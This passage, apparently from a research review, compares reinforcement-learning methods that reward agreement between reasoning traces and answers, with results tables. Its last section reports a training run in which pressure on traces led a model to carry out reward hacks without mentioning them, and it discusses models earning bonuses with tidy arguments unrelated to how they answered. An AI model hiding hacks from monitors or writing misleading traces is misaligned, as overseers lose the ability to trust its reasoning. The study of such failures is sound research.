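- 0 otherwise.

The largest bonus goes to answers that are right both times, which encourages traces that name an option's content instead of its letter.

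| Measure | GRPO | ACRE |
|---|---|---|
| Same option after shuffling, MMVU | 49.8% | 74.6% |
| Same option after shuffling, VideoMME | 25.6% | 29.6% |
| Trace agrees with answer, MMVU | 79.7% | 82.8% |
| Trace agrees with answer, MathVista | 81.3% | 87.5% |
| Average accuracy, three video benchmarks | 61.5% | 63.7% |
| Average accuracy, two mathematics benchmarks | 58.3% | 59.8% |

On MMVU, agreement after shuffling rose by almost 25 points, but ACRE trains this quantity. Agreement between trace and answer, which GPT-4o-mini judged separately, rose by only 3 points, returning to about its pre-GRPO level of 82.3%. It rose more on MathVista, passing its pre-GRPO level of 85.2%. Human experts also found more agreement on both benchmarks, but in samples of 50 the differences were only four responses on MathVista and two on MMVU.

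ACRE does not require the model to use its trace. A model that got the right answer from the video without using the trace would choose it both times and receive the full bonus. The method takes fairly little extra computation, since the second attempt reuses the trace and generates only a short answer, but it needs questions with options to shuffle.

Self-consistency sampling, by Wang and colleagues, repeats part of the reasoning as well. It cuts a trace short, adds slight noise to the image, and has the model finish the trace several times. The bonus is:

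c × (N − number of different answers) / N

N is the number of possible answers and c sets the size of the bonus. Suppose a question has four options and the model finishes the trace four times. The bonus is 0.75c if it chooses B every time and 0.25c if it chooses B, C, B and D. Wang and colleagues reason that a sound trace leads to one answer, while a flawed one leaves the model to guess.

The bonus does not depend on whether the repeated answer is right, so it also rewards a trace that consistently leads to the same wrong answer, or a model that ignores its trace and always reads the same answer from the image. The method worked best when it kept about 80% of the trace, and a trace that has settled the answer by that point will usually receive the full bonus. CIR, by contrast, gives a higher reward when an answer is settled late. The two methods may therefore encourage different behavior,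 although both aim to make reasoning more reliable.

The bonus raised accuracy on six benchmarks by 0.9 points with GRPO and by 7.7 points with RLOO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. The RLOO gain is large partly because RLOO alone reached only 57.8%, below the 58.6% from SFT. With the bonus, RLOO reached 65.5%, one point above GRPO with the same bonus.

Wang and colleagues also had people check right answers for unfaithful reasoning, which they found in 25.0% of cases before training and 21.2% afterwards. Checks by two language models showed declines of about the same size. The human check is independent of the bonus, but it compares the trained model only with the untrained one. Without figures for a model trained on outcomes alone, we can't tell how much of the small improvement came from the bonus.

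### Traces that make the right answer likely

In GRPO-CARE, Chen and colleagues reward traces that make the right answer likely. They keep a second copy of the model and update it slowly, so that it lags behind the model in training. The bonus works as follows:

1. The program keeps only responses that are at least as accurate as the group's average.
2. The slow copy reads the question, the video and each remaining trace. The program records the average probability per token that the copy gives to the response's answer, up to a limit of 0.95.
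3. The program averages these probabilities and subtracts 0.01.
4. Each response at or above that level gets a bonus of 0.5 if its answer is right.

Suppose three right answers have probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60. The limit lowers the highest to 0.95, and the threshold is about 0.81, so only the responses at 0.99 and 0.90 get the bonus. All three answer the same question from the same video, so the differences in probability must come mostly from their traces.

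The comparison stops working when the copy can get the answer from the video alone, because it may then give that answer a probability above 0.95 after every trace. All correct responses then get the bonus, so it doesn't favor one trace over another or penalize a model for ignoring its trace. A response can also easily earn the bonus by stating the answer in its last line, even if the reasoning before it is poor.

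The penalty for drifting from the original model had reduced consistency, and the team dropped it. The table shows the effect of dropping it separately from the effect of the bonus. The team used GPT-4.1 to judge whether each trace supported its answer.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar settings | Accuracy, hardest set | Trace supports answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with drift penalty | 52.3% | 46.7% | 57.9% |
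| GRPO without drift penalty | 55.4% | 51.3% | 70.0% |
| Bonus proportional to the probability | 56.6% | 50.6% | 80.3% |
| Bonus if the copy answers correctly from the trace | 55.2% | 49.4% | 86.4% |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0% | 53.4% | 82.4% |

Removing the drift penalty, without changing the reward for answers, produced about half of the 24.5-point gain in consistency, and the bonus produced the rest. The judge's test differs from the quantity that the bonus rewards, so the gain is reasonably good evidence that traces and answers came to agree more often, but it doesn't show that the answers depended more on the traces.

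Consistency was highest in a version where the slow copy wrote a new answer after each trace and the model earned a bonus if that answer was right. This is a stricter test of the trace than requiring the answer to have a high probability, but accuracy was lower than with GRPO-CARE. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the randomness of sampling a new answer each time.

### Ranking the right answers

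Jia and colleagues had a judge model rank all the correct responses to a question by the quality of their reasoning. Each correct response scored one point for every other one ranked below it and half a point for every tie. They divided this score by the number of other correct responses and subtracted the group's average.

For example, the judge might rank A first, B and C joint second, and D last, giving them scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Subtracting the average score of 0.5 gives bonuses of +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Adding the usual reward of 1 gives totals of 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Wrong answers still get 0, so even the worst-argued right answer earns more than any wrong one.

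The team compared this with two other ways of grading the reasoning. In one, the judge gave each response a separate score between 0 and 1. In the other, a smaller model marked every step as true or false, and the bonus was the share of true steps. All the runs used the same starting model, image questions and drift penalty.

| Added reward | Right answers | Right and consistent | Right but contradictory |
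|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 47.4% | 6.2% |
| Step scores | 49.1% | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| Separate score for each response | 53.8% | 52.3% | 1.5% |
| Ranking | 55.9% | 54.7% | 1.2% |

All three kinds of grading kept correct answers that contradicted their reasoning rare. This is the clearest evidence that the reward contributes to contradictions, because only the reward differed between runs. Other factors matter too, since training the same model on arithmetic had reduced contradictions without any grading of the reasoning.

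The step scores did badly because the model answered fewer questions correctly, not because it contradicted itself more. Jia and colleagues suspect that the scoring model became less reliable once the traces no longer resembled those it was trained on. The formula may also have contributed, since a wrong answer with convincing steps could earn almost a full point, as much as a right answer with poor steps. But the separate scores had the same weakness without lowering accuracy, so the formula can't be the whole explanation.

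Ranking needs one call to the judge per question, while separate scores need eight, one for each response. When the team repeated the judging four times on the same responses, the rewards also varied 37.6% less with ranking than with separate scores. Some of that difference may be automatic, because the ranking bonus is always zero for wrong answers and for groups with only one right answer. The formula for converting ranks to rewards mattered little, as the share of answers that were both right and consistent ranged only from 53.2% to 54.7% across four formulas.

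The ranking judge assesses the reasoning from the text of the question, trace and answer, without seeing the image. The instructions for the separate scores tell the judge not to count a detail as an error if it could plausibly have come from the image. A trace could therefore describe a triangle that isn't there and still score well. A model could also earn the bonus by writing a tidy argument for an answer it had reached without using its trace. Unlike the reward, the evaluation checked whether the trace and answer agreed, but it too relied on a language model reading the text.

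### Two models in competition

Beliaev (2026), in *Agon*, tries to improve reasoning without a judge. Two versions of the same model take turns as drafter and challenger. The drafter writes solutions and trains with ordinary GRPO. The challenger reads the summary that follows the drafter's private reasoning, with the final answer removed, and then solves the problem itself. Its reward is:

2 × (challenger is right) + 1 × (challenger is right and drafter is wrong) + 0.5 × (correct format)

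On hard mathematics problems, the trained pair got about twice as many answers right on the first attempt as a model trained with GRPO alone. Extra computation does not explain the gain, because an untrained pair that also used two passes per problem did only slightly better than GRPO. Swapping roles during training also raised the score, from 52 with fixed roles to 61.

Agon's reward is still outcome-only, since its formula contains only the correctness of two answers and the format, although Beliaev describes the method as an implicit grading of reasoning. A challenger that ignored its own trace would earn as much as one that used it, provided both were right. The drafter's reward doesn't depend on how the challenger uses its solution either, so a flaw that the challenger exploits brings the drafter no penalty beyond the usual one for a wrong answer. Agon's gains in accuracy suggest that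 models can learn to use another model's solution well, which is different from relying on their own reasoning.

### When training changes only what the model writes

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) illustrates a risk of training on the text of a trace. The analysis concerns reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. The measurements, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, come from a small run in which training put direct pressure on the written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

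During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the traces, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the pressure on the traces caused the change, although the comparison covers only two runs.

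The 61% figure probably overstates how many hacks the model stopped mentioning. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and the 26% increase applies to their number. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Much of the drop in hacking-related words would have come from the model writing less about hacks it still mentioned.

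The loan experiment showed that a trace can omit a shortcut without being detached from the answer. A grader that read only the traces would have recorded an improvement while the behaviour got worse. SR and the ranking judge could fail in a similar way because both reward how a trace looks to another model. They reward clear reasoning and do not penalise admissions, so they may give a model little incentive to hide what it is doing, but it could still learn to write a better argument without changing how it reaches its answer. Cutting or swapping the traces of Jia and colleagues' ranking-trained model would test whether it learned to do this.
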